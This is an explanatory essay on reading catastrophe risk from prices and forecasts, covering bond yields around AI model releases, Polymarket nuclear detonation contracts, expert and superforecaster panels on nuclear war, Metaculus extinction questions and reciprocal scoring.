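The pattern for the 17 releases is fairly convincing over three weeks and less so over six. Its direction stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any three releases, although dropping some combinations made it statistically insignificant. GPT-4 had been a concern because it came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The direction also stayed the same when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. But 16 of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the periods overlap and there are fewer independent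 observations than releases.

### Turning the fall into beliefs

Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the formula above to work out what investors might have come to believe. They found that the real rates implied by bond prices for ten to twenty years ahead fell by 0.098 points per release compared with other dates. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered rates most for the most distant years, but they found no sign of this. The remaining explanations were changes in expected growth and in the chance of an extreme outcome.

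If changes in expected growth explain the whole 0.098-point fall in yields per release, and risk aversion is 2, expected annual growth fell by half that amount, or 0.049 points. If the fall is instead due entirely to extreme outcomes, meaning either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters, their combined annual probability fell by 0.098 points per release. Both outcomes have the same effect on bond prices, so this could mean that investors had become less afraid of extinction, less hopeful of abundance, or some mixture.

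Over 30 releases, the falls add up to 1.47 percentage points of growth or 2.93 percentage points of annual probability. Both are hard to believe. The first would cut growth from 1.8% a year to about 0.3%. The second would mean that investors in 2022 put the chance of an extreme outcome at 2.93% a year or more, which is at least 59% over thirty years, because a probability can't fall below zero. Their starting estimate could have been lower only if their estimates rose again between releases.

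An ordinary Treasury and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day both become worthless if humanity dies out first, so a change in extinction risk should change their prices by the same proportion. But long-dated ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked ones around the releases. Something besides the chance of extreme outcomes must have changed, and Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors came to expect lower long-run inflation.

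### Other reasons for yields to fall

Several economists have proposed ways that yields could fall even if investors expect AI to speed up growth. Caleb Maresca of New York University suggests that the gains may go mostly to shareholders, while the people who buy safe bonds save more because they expect their wages to suffer. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes his result that the safe real rate could fall to nearly zero while growth rose from 2% to 11%. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), however, Maresca had found that rates could rise well before any breakthrough, as households competed to build up wealth before AI took over their work. The direction of the effect evidently depends on who gains from AI and how they invest, which nobody knows in advance.

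Ricardo Caballero's explanation is that AI makes wealthy people richer, and they save much of the gain, which drives up the price of safe assets. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi have some evidence against this second explanation. The price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases, though it should have fallen if investors thought default had become less likely.

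None of these theories clearly explains why yields didn't rise after disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the releases were not really disappointing. On a separate Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 releases that seemed disappointing, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

Share prices don't resolve the ambiguity. Fear of extinction should lower them, but faster growth could move them either way, because it raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. Neither the S&P 500 index of large American companies nor the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia showed a clear response to the releases.

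### Would anyone correct the price?

All of these inferences assume that well-informed investors would act on a fear of extinction, and the usual reason to expect this is that they could profit. Chow and his co-authors gave the example of a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds that would lose about 60% of its value if rates rose by three percentage points. A trader who foresaw the rise could make a large profit by betting against the fund.

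Critics answered that this trader benefits only if other investors change their minds while she still has time to spend the money. Most market errors are corrected when the event happens and everyone can see it, but extinction leaves nobody to pay the winner. Suppose a trader is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2035 but sees only a 10% chance that other investors will become frightened before then. Her expected gain from the bet is about 6%, before the cost of holding it for years. If she is wrong about AI, she may also lose her job. She might reasonably decide to take a long holiday instead of making the trade, in which case her belief would not affect the yield.

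Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They conceded that the bet would fail if AI killed everyone overnight, before investors noticed the danger, but thought this required both a very sudden catastrophe and unusually slow markets. If AI instead caused serious accidents or rapid growth for several years beforehand, rates would probably rise in time for the trader to profit. This is a good reply if change is gradual, but the critics have the better argument about sudden extinction. Low yields are therefore stronger evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth than that they don't expect to die.

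The three researchers also argued that a pessimist can gain by borrowing, whatever other investors believe. Someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest expects to repay only $5 on average. She should keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100%. In practice, banks rarely make large unsecured loans that fall due decades later, as Colbourn found on a smaller scale. Pessimists can still save less, but the critics estimate that tens of millions of people would have to do so to move world interest rates noticeably. In the critics' view, the yield on a long-term bond therefore reflects the beliefs of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed traders.

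Some readers of the 2023 post doubted that traders had thought about the question. One argued that a price can only reflect what traders believe, and that almost none of them had assigned any probability to transformative AI. Another said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street makes multi-year bets on interest rates. Others replied that investors could hardly have overlooked AI, given how much attention it had attracted.

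Readers also debated Covid-19 as a test of investors' foresight. American shares began to crash on 20 February 2020, although some forecasters had been warning of a pandemic since late January. One reader thought this showed that investors had been slow. Another had changed his mind after finding that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Even if investors were slow, they were only a few weeks late in reacting to an event that soon became obvious to everybody.

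The bond movements around AI releases are better evidence on whether investors pay attention to AI. If the pattern is real, enough investors were reacting to AI by 2025 to move one of the world's largest markets. But yields fell when AI seemed to be arriving sooner, whereas a growing fear of extinction should have raised them.

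## Forecasting nuclear war with markets and with panels

A bond yield reflects expectations about growth, inflation and government borrowing as well as any fear of catastrophe, so a contract that pays out on a single event should be easier to interpret. From at least 2023 until March 2026, Polymarket took bets on whether a nuclear weapon would explode, and several groups have put similar questions to panels of forecasters and nuclear specialists. The market's price reached 22%, while many of the panels' estimates come to less than 1% a year.

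### Polymarket's detonation contracts

The contract for 2025 paid $1 if a nuclear weapon exploded anywhere on Earth or in space that year. The rules, reproduced in Orrery's *Nuclear weapon detonation in 2025?*, counted attacks, accidents and tests, but not dirty bombs, which use ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. Other contracts had nearly the same rules but different dates.

According to Altcoinlog's *Polymarket Pulls Nuclear Detonation Market as Insider Trading Scrutiny Closes In*, the 2023 contract reached 19 cents and every contract before 2026 resolved "No". The best figures for trading volume come from pages that copy Polymarket's records, such as Struct's *Will a nuclear weapon detonate in 2024*.

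| Period | Amount traded | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nearly $700,000 | No | Altcoinlog |
| July–December 2024 | $5 million | No | Struct |
| December 2024–March 2025 | $585,000 | No | Struct |
| December 2024–June 2025 | $1 million | No | Struct |
| January–December 2025 | $2.9 million | No | Orrery |
| 17 December 2025–31 March 2026 | $761,000 | Removed early | Struct |
| 5 November 2025–30 June 2026 | $328,000 | Removed early | Struct |
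| 17 December 2025–31 December 2026 | $139,000 | Removed early | Struct |

The prices would be alarming as forecasts of nuclear war alone, but buyers would also have won if any country had tested a weapon. North Korea did so in 2006, 2009, 2013, 2016 and 2017, and no other country has announced a test since 1998. A nuclear weapon therefore exploded in 5 of the 27 years from 1999 to 2025, so a forecaster who knew nothing else might have put the chance of an explosion in any new year at 19%.

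People with no money at stake gave similar answers. In December 2025, the public crowd in Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2027, will a nuclear device be detonated somewhere in the world?* (2025) put the chance at 29%, counting tests. The site's final forecast was 1% on the narrower question of whether Russia or Belarus would detonate a nuclear device outside their own territory before September 2025.

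The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. On 3 March, Polymarket posted on X that its market showed a 22% chance of a nuclear detonation that year. After a backlash, it deleted the post and took down the contracts, as The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reported.

The contracts Polymarket removed had probably been open for longer than the "few hours on Tuesday" reported in 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026*. One counted detonations from 5 November and the other two from 17 December, and contracts normally start counting around the day they open. The few hours were probably the time between the post and the removal. Reports of the amount traded ranged from at least $650,000 in The Block, which used a saved copy of the page, to close to $1 million in 404 Media. The three contracts in the table add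 up to $1.23 million, but only $139,000 of that, from 365 traders, was on the year-end contract that produced the 22% headline.

Polymarket kept some nuclear questions. In early June, Struct still showed a contract on whether Russia would test a nuclear weapon by the end of the month. People had traded $4.58 million on it, nearly four times as much as on the three removed contracts combined.

### Why a small risk gets a large price

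Even a contract limited to nuclear attacks would be a poor guide to a small risk. If it runs for a year and the true chance of an attack is 1%, a "No" contract will pay 99 cents on average. A trader who can earn 4.5% elsewhere will pay only 99/1.045, or 94.7 cents, for it today. A "Yes" and a "No" together always pay $1, so betting against an attack makes sense for her only if "Yes" costs at least 5.3 cents. For a true chance *p*, an interest rate *r* and *T* years to the deadline, the lowest price at which it pays to bet against the event is

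1 − (1 − *p*)/(1 + *r*)^*T*

If the true chance were 0.1% instead of 1%, this price would be 4.4 cents. A tenfold difference in risk would therefore change it by less than a cent.

A buyer who knew the chance was 1% would pay less than a cent for "Yes". But a few people who overpay can keep the price near 5 cents, because nobody gains by pushing it lower. Gamblers tend to overpay for long shots. At racetracks, for example, they lose more on outsiders than on favourites. Some buyers may also enjoy a cheap bet on a dramatic event.

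A platform can reduce the distortion by paying interest on the money traders have tied up. In 2025 Polymarket began paying 4% a year on holdings in selected long-dated contracts. At that rate, the lowest price in the example would fall from 5.3 cents to 1.5 cents.

Interest explains only a small part of the prices in March 2026, though. With ten months to run, a trader with the same 4.5% alternative would have expected to do better by betting against the 22% price unless she put the chance of a detonation above 19%. The last trades that Struct shows for the contract ending on 31 March were at just under 5 cents, at about the time of the removal. Four weeks' interest is worth about a third of a cent, so anyone who thought the risk negligible could have expected to make about 5% in a month by betting against it. One trader risked about $2,620 to win $135, but most of these trades were for less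 than $10. In a market this thin, a price can stay wrong because few people want to risk much money correcting it.

### Should anyone bet on war?

The objection that ended the Pentagon's Policy Analysis Market in 2003 came up again in 2026, with better evidence. The Block reported that newly created accounts earned roughly $1 million by betting on American strikes against Iran shortly before the strikes began. In January, an anonymous trader made more than $400,000 by betting on the arrest of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, just before it happened. According to Altcoinlog, Israeli authorities charged two people with using classified intelligence to bet on an earlier war with Iran.

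Hanson has long argued that insiders make prices more accurate, which is the purpose of a forecasting market. An officer who had seen preparations for a launch might move the price by trading before any newspaper reported them. But the other side could see the same price and might decide to strike first. Ordinary traders also have less reason to take part if they expect to lose to insiders, and a market on a rare event already has few traders.

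Critics also fear that somebody will cause a disaster to win a bet. This fear is far-fetched for a nuclear attack, because nobody able to order one would do it for a share of $139,000. It is more plausible for smaller events that one person can cause, and for bets on individuals. In April 2026 Polymarket removed a market on American pilots shot down over Iran and said it should never have posted it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Polymarket apologizes after letting users bet on downed U.S. pilots in Iran*).

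Traders would probably also dispute how the markets were resolved. Polymarket's rules relied on "a preponderance of credible reporting", and Orrery notes that holders of a digital token called UMA decide unclear cases. They might have to rule on a small underground test that one government alleged and another denied. Kalshi faced such a dispute after Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, died. Traders had bet $54 million on his fate. Kalshi angered many traders by settling at the last traded price instead of paying in full, under a clause meant to stop people profiting from a death.

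Kalshi operates under American regulation, and its chief executive, Tarek Mansour, said regulated markets "are not allowed to do war markets". In 2024 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees event contracts, proposed a rule against contracts on war, terrorism and assassination, but had not adopted it by March 2026. The commission's chair, Michael Selig, said that month that new rules were coming. Polymarket ran its war markets offshore, largely beyond the commission's reach.

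Polymarket generally defends its markets by saying that their odds predict better than experts. The analyst Dustin Gouker replied that the small benefit of knowing the odds of a nuclear detonation does not justify letting people speculate on it. He is probably right about these contracts, because their prices mostly reflected the chance of a nuclear test and could not have measured a 1% risk of war. The case for markets on near misses would be stronger.

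### Asking forecasters about nuclear attacks

Panels don't tie up forecasters' money, and their organisers can ask about exactly the event that concerns them. In 2018 Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether a state would carry out a nuclear attack that killed at least one person before 2021. Their average forecast was 1%, or about 0.4% a year. They also gave an 84% chance that such an attack, if it happened, would involve fewer than ten weapons.

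Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, combined these forecasts with expert surveys and historical data in 2019. She estimated the annual chance of nuclear war at 1.1%, and of one between the United States and Russia at 0.38%, but warned that the figures were "deceptively precise". One of her historical inputs was that only one war in 74 years had involved the use of nuclear weapons, which suggests an annual chance of 1.4%. But only one country had such weapons in 1945, so it didn't have to fear nuclear retaliation.

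Her figure became a reference point after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2022 Samotsvety (2022), a group with a strong record in forecasting competitions, wanted to know whether people should leave London. Five of its members and three other forecasters estimated the chance that a nuclear explosion there would kill a given resident within a month. Peter Scoblic, a nuclear policy specialist who had worked for the US Senate, then published his own estimates.

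| Step | Samotsvety | Scoblic |
|---|---|---|
| NATO and Russia exchange nuclear fire within a month | 0.067% | 0.10% |
| If so, a weapon hits London | 18% | 65% |
| If so, a well-informed resident has not escaped | 25% | 70% |
| If so, the resident dies | 78% | 78% |
| Overall chance of death | 24 in a million | 370 in a million |

Samotsvety's figure corresponds to about ten hours of lost life for someone with fifty years left, so the group advised against leaving. Scoblic's figure is fifteen times higher. Their estimates of whether a nuclear exchange would start differ by only about half, and most of the gap comes from their estimates of what would happen afterwards. Nobody has data on that, because no two nuclear powers have ever used nuclear weapons against each other.

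Scoblic thought that putting the chance of a strike on London at 18% implied too much confidence that leaders could keep a nuclear war limited, a question strategists have argued about since the start of the Cold War. Samotsvety answered that uncertainty need not mean 50%, since complete ignorance about four possible outcomes, such as an accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe and a strike on London, would give each of them 25%. But Scoblic rightly pointed out that counting outcomes can't settle the question, because one could divide containment into many smaller outcomes and make the chance of a strike on London as low as one liked. Samotsvety had a better argument about evacuation. The disagreement there was partly about timing, since Scoblic had imagined residents trying to leave after a nuclear war had begun in Europe, while Samotsvety had in mind readers who would leave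 at earlier warning signs.

Samotsvety's result also depended on how the group combined its forecasts. It took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a lot of weight to very low estimates. The ordinary average of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, but the geometric method gives about 1%. The highest of the eight estimates of the chance of death was more than a million times the lowest. Samotsvety dropped those two and got 24 in a million. It would have got 3 in a million if it had kept all eight.

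### Two forecasts from the autumn of 2022

By October 2022 Russia was losing ground in Ukraine, and seven forecasters gave new estimates. Samotsvety reported that their combined estimate was a 16% chance of Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year, with individual answers from 0.5% to 42%. One forecaster mentioned a rule of thumb against going below 5% when a decision depends on a single person. Later that autumn another panel, in *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon*, gave a 4% chance of a hostile nuclear detonation in Europe before 30 April 2023, less than half its forecast three weeks earlier.

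Russia did not use a nuclear weapon, so the forecaster who said 0.5% has a much better Brier score on the question than the one who said 42%. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because if the true chance had been 42%, there would still have been a 58% chance of the same outcome.

American officials were more worried. US intelligence agencies reportedly saw a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson, according to *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Russia withdrew from the city in November before its troops were surrounded, so nobody can score the forecast. Fear of escalation was part of the reason the United States hesitated to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

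The Carnegie researchers wanted to know why people disagree so much, so in 2024 they held three workshops, on North Korea, Russia and China, with 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts. Participants read about imaginary crises in 2029 that had already killed 25 people. They estimated the chance that each crisis would cross each of several thresholds, from another 100 deaths, through a nuclear alert and the first use of a nuclear weapon, to an attack on an American state. They could discuss their reasons but had to keep their estimates private until everyone had finished.

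Their estimates still varied enormously. The researchers attributed this to real disagreement about how wars escalate, such as whether anyone could control a conflict after the first nuclear explosion. But most participants agreed that an adversary would probably begin with a test or demonstration, and that the United States would be unlikely to respond to it with a nuclear weapon. This is another reason to treat a detonation and a nuclear war as separate events.

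### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

The largest survey of specialists came from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters in two rounds between March and August 2024. The experts had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Participants earned $525 on average, not counting prizes still to be awarded for good reasoning and for accuracy on some questions. The median participant worked for nine hours. In addition, 401 members of the public answered a shorter version.

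The main question was whether nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5%, the median superforecaster 1% and the median member of the public 10%. The middle half of the experts' forecasts ranged from 1% to 18.5%. Those with high forecasts cited conflicts between nuclear powers and the decline of arms control, while those with low ones cited deterrence and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945.

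Participants also forecast nuclear explosions before 2030, not counting tests.

| Kind of explosion | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 1% | 0.5% |
| Attack in the mistaken belief that the other side had already launched | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Accident | 1% | 0.05% |

The median expert's forecast of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people would rise fourfold, to about 20%, after a deliberate attack.

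These medians do not fit together well. The probabilities of deliberate and mistaken attacks add up to 2.3% by 2030, or roughly 8% by 2045 if the risk stays constant. If one in five attacks led to a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe by 2045 would be less than 2%, yet the experts' median was 5%. The experts may have expected the danger to grow after 2030. Most individuals may also have given consistent answers even though the medians are inconsistent, which can happen when a few people give very high answers.

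The gap between the two groups matters to funders. Experts thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25%, and that spending $500 million would raise the chance of creating one from 15% to 25%. Multiplying the experts' medians, including their estimate of the risk itself, gives a 1-in-800 chance of preventing at least 10 million deaths, or about $40,000 per life saved. The median superforecaster estimates were a 15% cut in risk and a rise in the network's chances from 10% to 18%, which gives about $420,000 per life saved. The fivefold disagreement about the danger becomes a tenfold disagreement about the project's value because superforecasters also expected less from the network.

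### Comparing the forecasts on one scale

If *P* is the chance of an event within *T* years and the risk is constant, the annual chance is

1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

| Event | Forecast | Annual chance |
|---|---|---|
| Any detonation, including tests | Good Judgment Open crowd, December 2025 | 27% |
| | Polymarket price, March 2026 | 26% |
| Nuclear attack | Russian attack in Ukraine, Samotsvety, October 2022 | 16% |
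| | Attack in Europe, second panel, autumn 2022 | 8% |
| | Attack by any state, superforecasters, 2018 | 0.4% |
| | Deliberate attack, experts, 2024 | 0.2% |
| | Deliberate attack, superforecasters, 2024 | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war between Russia and NATO or the United States | Scoblic, 2022 | 1.25% |
| | Samotsvety, March 2022 | 0.8% |
| | Rodriguez, 2019 | 0.4% |
| At least 1 million deaths | Oxford conference, 2008 | 0.4% |
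| More than 10 million deaths | Public, 2024 | 0.5% |
| | Experts, 2024 | 0.25% |
| | Superforecasters, 2024 | 0.05% |

Constant risk is a poor assumption in a crisis. In October 2022 Samotsvety's forecasters gave a 5.3% chance of a Russian nuclear attack in the first month. At that monthly rate, the chance over a year would be 48%, but they gave 16% because they expected the danger to pass. The two forecasts from that autumn therefore cover an unusually dangerous period and are not directly comparable with the others.

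Outside that period, the panels' estimates for an attack or a war range from about 0.1% to 1.25% a year. The price of a one-year contract on the same events could not distinguish between these estimates. A trader who could earn 4.5% elsewhere would need a price of at least 4.4 cents to bet against the event if they believed the lowest estimate, and 5.5 cents if they believed the highest. Panels can at least express the difference, although nobody yet knows which panel is right.

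### What eighty years of survival can show

The decades since 1945 without a nuclear war may make the risk look lower than it is, because nobody would be left to study a history that ended in extinction. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom made this argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but it also applies to other causes of extinction.

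Let *P* be the chance that a disaster would have happened by now, and *Q* the chance that observers would survive it. Among the possible histories that still contain observers, the proportion with a disaster in the past is

*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50% and *Q* is 10%, the proportion is only 9%. Observers who estimated the risk from their own past would on average underestimate it by a factor of more than five. If *Q* is zero, they will never find a disaster in their past, however likely it was.

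Most nuclear disasters would leave plenty of observers. A war that killed 10 million people, the event in the 2024 survey, would spare more than 99% of humanity, so the correction is negligible. If a war would have left only a 50% chance of there being observers today, a true risk of 50% would look like 33% to those observers. This error is smaller than the fivefold gap between the estimates of experts and superforecasters.

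The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejected the anthropic-shadow correction altogether in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). One reason to doubt the correction is that survival is more likely if the risk was low, so survivors should count their own existence as evidence of low risk. The 2010 argument leaves out this evidence because it assumes that survivors exist and considers only what they would see.

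The dispute affects how to interpret nuclear near misses. In 1960 an American warning system detected the rising Moon and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. Rodriguez cites a list of eighteen close calls caused by accidents, and suggests that either the world was lucky or the safeguards work well enough to catch such mistakes. If each incident had a 10% chance of starting a war, the chance of all eighteen ending peacefully would be only 15%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be 83%. The peaceful record favours the 1% figure over the 10% figure by a factor of about 5.6. If a war would have left only a 50% chance of observers today, the 2010 correction reduces that factor to 3.5.

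Either way, the record is evidence against a 10% chance per incident, but it does little to show whether the chance was 1% or 0.1%. To judge that, historians have to examine how close each incident came to a launch. Rodriguez noticed that many ended when officers found no other sign of an attack and concluded that the alarm was false. She took this as very weak evidence that the safeguards work. Governments may still be keeping more recent incidents secret.

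## Scoring answers that come too late: Metaculus's catastrophe questions and reciprocal scoring

On Metaculus, anyone can forecast whether humanity will suffer a catastrophe before 2100. Users earn points instead of money, so they don't have to tie up savings for decades as traders in a market would. But they won't get the points until the century is over, so researchers have looked for ways to reward such forecasts sooner.

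The best-known set of these questions is the Ragnarök series, named after the end of the world in Norse myth. A user, Tamay (2018), started it in October 2018 with *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*. The decrease must happen within a five-year period, and today would mean a net loss of about 800 million people. Further questions are about what the cause will be if such a catastrophe happens. Others are about whether a catastrophe with a particular cause, if it happens, will cut the population by 95% or more, which would leave about 400 million people.

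To get the chance of near-extinction from AI, one multiplies the chance of a catastrophe, the chance that AI is the cause, and the chance that a catastrophe caused by AI kills nearly everyone:

0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30 = 2.6%

In late October 2025, the 35% came from 413 forecasters and the 30% from 304. The 25% comes from 468 forecasters on Metaculus's *Ragnarök Question Series*. The same calculation works for other causes.

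| Cause | Chance that it causes the catastrophe | Chance that the population then falls by 95% | Near-extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Other risks | 20.6% | 23.9% | 1.7% |
| Nuclear war | 22% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 10% | 1% | 0.04% |

Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference gave AI a 5% chance of killing a billion people and the same chance of causing extinction. Metaculus users put the chance of an AI catastrophe higher, at almost 9%, but they expect most such catastrophes to leave more than 5% of humanity alive.

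The second row is odd, since forecasters gave unnamed dangers four times as much chance of nearly ending humanity as nuclear war. Tamay added the question about other causes only in December 2021, and 33 people had answered it, compared with 272 answers to the nuclear war question. Different people answer each question, so nobody has to make the probabilities consistent. The four causes in the table, plus 9% for natural pandemics and the 3% that Metaculus users gave nanotechnology, add up to about 90%, which would leave only 10% for engineered pathogens.

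The estimates for AI have also moved a lot. The estimated chance of near-extinction after an AI catastrophe was 45% when Metaculus had 241 answers, 22% in August 2025 and 30% that October. The rise from 22% to 30% alone raised the product from 1.9% to 2.6%. That rise seems more likely to come from a change in who had answered than from anything people learned about AI in those weeks.

Forecasters disagree even more than these changes suggest. The middle half of their answers ran from 10% to 60% for a catastrophe, from 10% to 67% for AI as the cause, and from 13% to 86% for near-extinction, though these ranges are not all from the same date. A forecaster at the bottom of all three ranges would put near-extinction from AI at 0.1%, and one at the top would put it at 34%.

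Another user, jzima, asked about complete extinction in *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017). In October 2025, the combined forecast of about 1,800 people was 1%. This is compatible with the Ragnarök figures if roughly one in five near-extinctions also kills the remaining 400 million people. But forecasters disagreed widely, and when Metaculus had 1,285 answers, the middle half ranged from 0.1% to 8%.

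### Points that arrive in 2100

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a catastrophe is *q*. Afterwards she may be dead or have more urgent concerns, so points are worth only a fraction *k* as much to her as they would be without a catastrophe. Even under a proper scoring rule, she then does best on average by reporting

*r* = *kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*)

If *k* is 1, she should report her true belief. If she believes 35% and *k* is one half, she should report 21%. For extinction, *k* is zero, so she should report zero whatever she believes.

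Few users can be chasing points this way, because most do not expect to be using Metaculus in 2100. Anyone who cares even a little about honest forecasting also has reason to ignore such a remote reward. The more serious problem is that users get no reward for working hard on the question. The incentive is even weaker for questions that assume a catastrophe, because Metaculus can only score forecasts of near-extinction after an AI catastrophe if such a catastrophe happens, which its users consider unlikely.

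Metaculus has a good record on questions that resolve quickly. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) cites Metaculus's own comparison, in which its amateur crowd outperformed public-health professionals on short-range questions about Covid-19. These forecasters could check new data every day and revise their forecasts, which nobody can do for an unprecedented catastrophe. This success shows that the site can combine scattered information well when such information exists.

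Metaculus's forecasts of rare events are hard to judge even after the questions resolve. According to *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a team of professional forecasters recruited by Metaculus gave a 0.35% chance of a full-scale nuclear war beginning in 2022 and about a 7% chance of a Russian nuclear test. Neither happened, but one year without nuclear war is weak evidence that the 0.35% estimate was accurate.

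### Predicting the other team

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Future of Humanity Institute Technical Report 2022-1), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed a way to give forecasters feedback within days, which they call reciprocal scoring. Organisers recruit people with excellent forecasting records and randomly divide them into two teams that cannot communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the closest predictions earn the largest prizes. A tournament held later in 2022 used this method for questions about extinction.

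Suppose the question is whether an engineered pandemic will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. After a week of research, a forecaster thinks the chance is 4%. She expects the other team to be just as careful and has no reason to think it will err in one direction. She gives a 60% chance that its median will be 2% and a 40% chance that it will be 7%, which average to 4%. If her penalty is the squared gap in percentage points, her expected penalties are:

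| Her forecast | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 × 5² = 10 |
| 4% | 0.6 × 2² + 0.4 × 3² = 6 |
| 7% | 0.6 × 5² = 15 |

She does best by reporting 4%, her honest estimate. If everyone reasons like this, honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning nobody can gain by changing only her own answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* described the accurate answer as a Schelling point, one people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

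A problem with reciprocal scoring is that forecasters can also coordinate on answers other than their best estimates. The economist John Maynard Keynes imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, so they stop asking which faces are prettiest. Similarly, Karger and colleagues describe three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if they all agree. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, because a forecaster who switches alone loses the prize.

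The proposed solution is to ensure that at least one of the three always does the serious work, and that the others know it. If the others also expect serious work to lead everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too. However, this argument depends on a prize that requires everyone to agree. In practice the researchers reward closeness to a median. One diligent person on a team of twelve can't move the median if the other eleven say zero, so a lazy consensus could survive.

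The researchers' formal model gives a better reason to expect honest answers. In it, forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. Let α be the weight a forecaster puts on being close to the truth and π the weight she puts on being close to the others. Her best forecast is

*f* = [α × (her estimate of the truth) + π × (her estimate of the others' average)] / (α + π)

Suppose everybody's research points to 500 million deaths and they put 10% of the weight on truth. If they expect the others to say zero, they will say 50 million. If they expect the others to reason the same way, they will say 95 million, and each further round of this reasoning raises the answer, to 135.5 million and so on up to 500 million. So even a slight concern for the truth undermines the lazy consensus, as long as people have done the research. The model also assumes that forecasters err independently and are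 equally likely to guess too high or too low.

The 2022 proposal includes rules against four ways this could go wrong:

- **Expecting bias.** A forecaster might think the other team is too worried about pandemics and adjust her answer upwards. Organisers should recruit superforecasters, whose records give each team reason to trust the other's judgement.
- **Private information.** A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article might ignore it if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. On a team of 50 people who share what they find, if each has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%.
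- **Laziness.** Organisers should require visible contributions to the team's discussion and give prizes for well-argued reasons.
- **Collusion.** Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number. Organisers should keep team membership secret, monitor discussions and use more than two teams.

The rule for private information works only for evidence that is fairly easy to find. If each person had a 1% chance of finding the article, the whole team would have a 60% chance of missing it, and the forecaster would be better off ignoring it.

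Forecasters who don't want to work out their own estimate of extinction risk would probably be more tempted to give a famous number than zero. Toby Ord's estimate of one in six is widely known among people who study these risks, and Karger and colleagues recommend that forecasters compare their own numbers with his. Two teams could both settle near it without secretly agreeing to.

### The two experiments of 2021

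The 2021 paper reports two tests of the method. In June of that year, Karger and colleagues asked members of the public to forecast the values of ten quantities on the last day of the month, including Covid-19 cases in New York, the oil price and the temperature in Sydney. For each one, people gave a best guess and four other figures to show how uncertain they were. After exclusions fixed in advance, 1,284 people remained.

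The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. In one, $100 prizes went to the five people whose forecasts were closest to what happened. In another, the same prizes went to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. The third group entered a lottery, with no reward for accuracy. The researchers also had 17 superforecasters answer the questions. The table shows each group's median error, in standard deviations from the lottery group's average error. More negative numbers are better.

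| Reward | People | Best guess only | All five figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Closeness to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best guesses, people who had to predict the superforecasters' forecasts did as well as those who had to predict the outcome (p = 0.40), and both groups beat the lottery group. On all five figures, the people predicting the superforecasters' forecasts did slightly worse than those predicting the outcome (p = 0.03).

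That second difference may have little to do with judgement. The researchers added up the squared distance of every figure from the outcome, and a forecaster can lower that total by moving all five figures towards her best guess, even if this makes her look more certain than she is. The group rewarded for outcomes typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two.

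The experiment is good evidence that people will try to be accurate when their reward depends on matching accurate forecasters. It did not test whether two teams predicting each other can avoid settling on an easy answer, because its participants were predicting a panel that was not trying to predict them. All the questions resolved within four weeks and had plenty of recent data.

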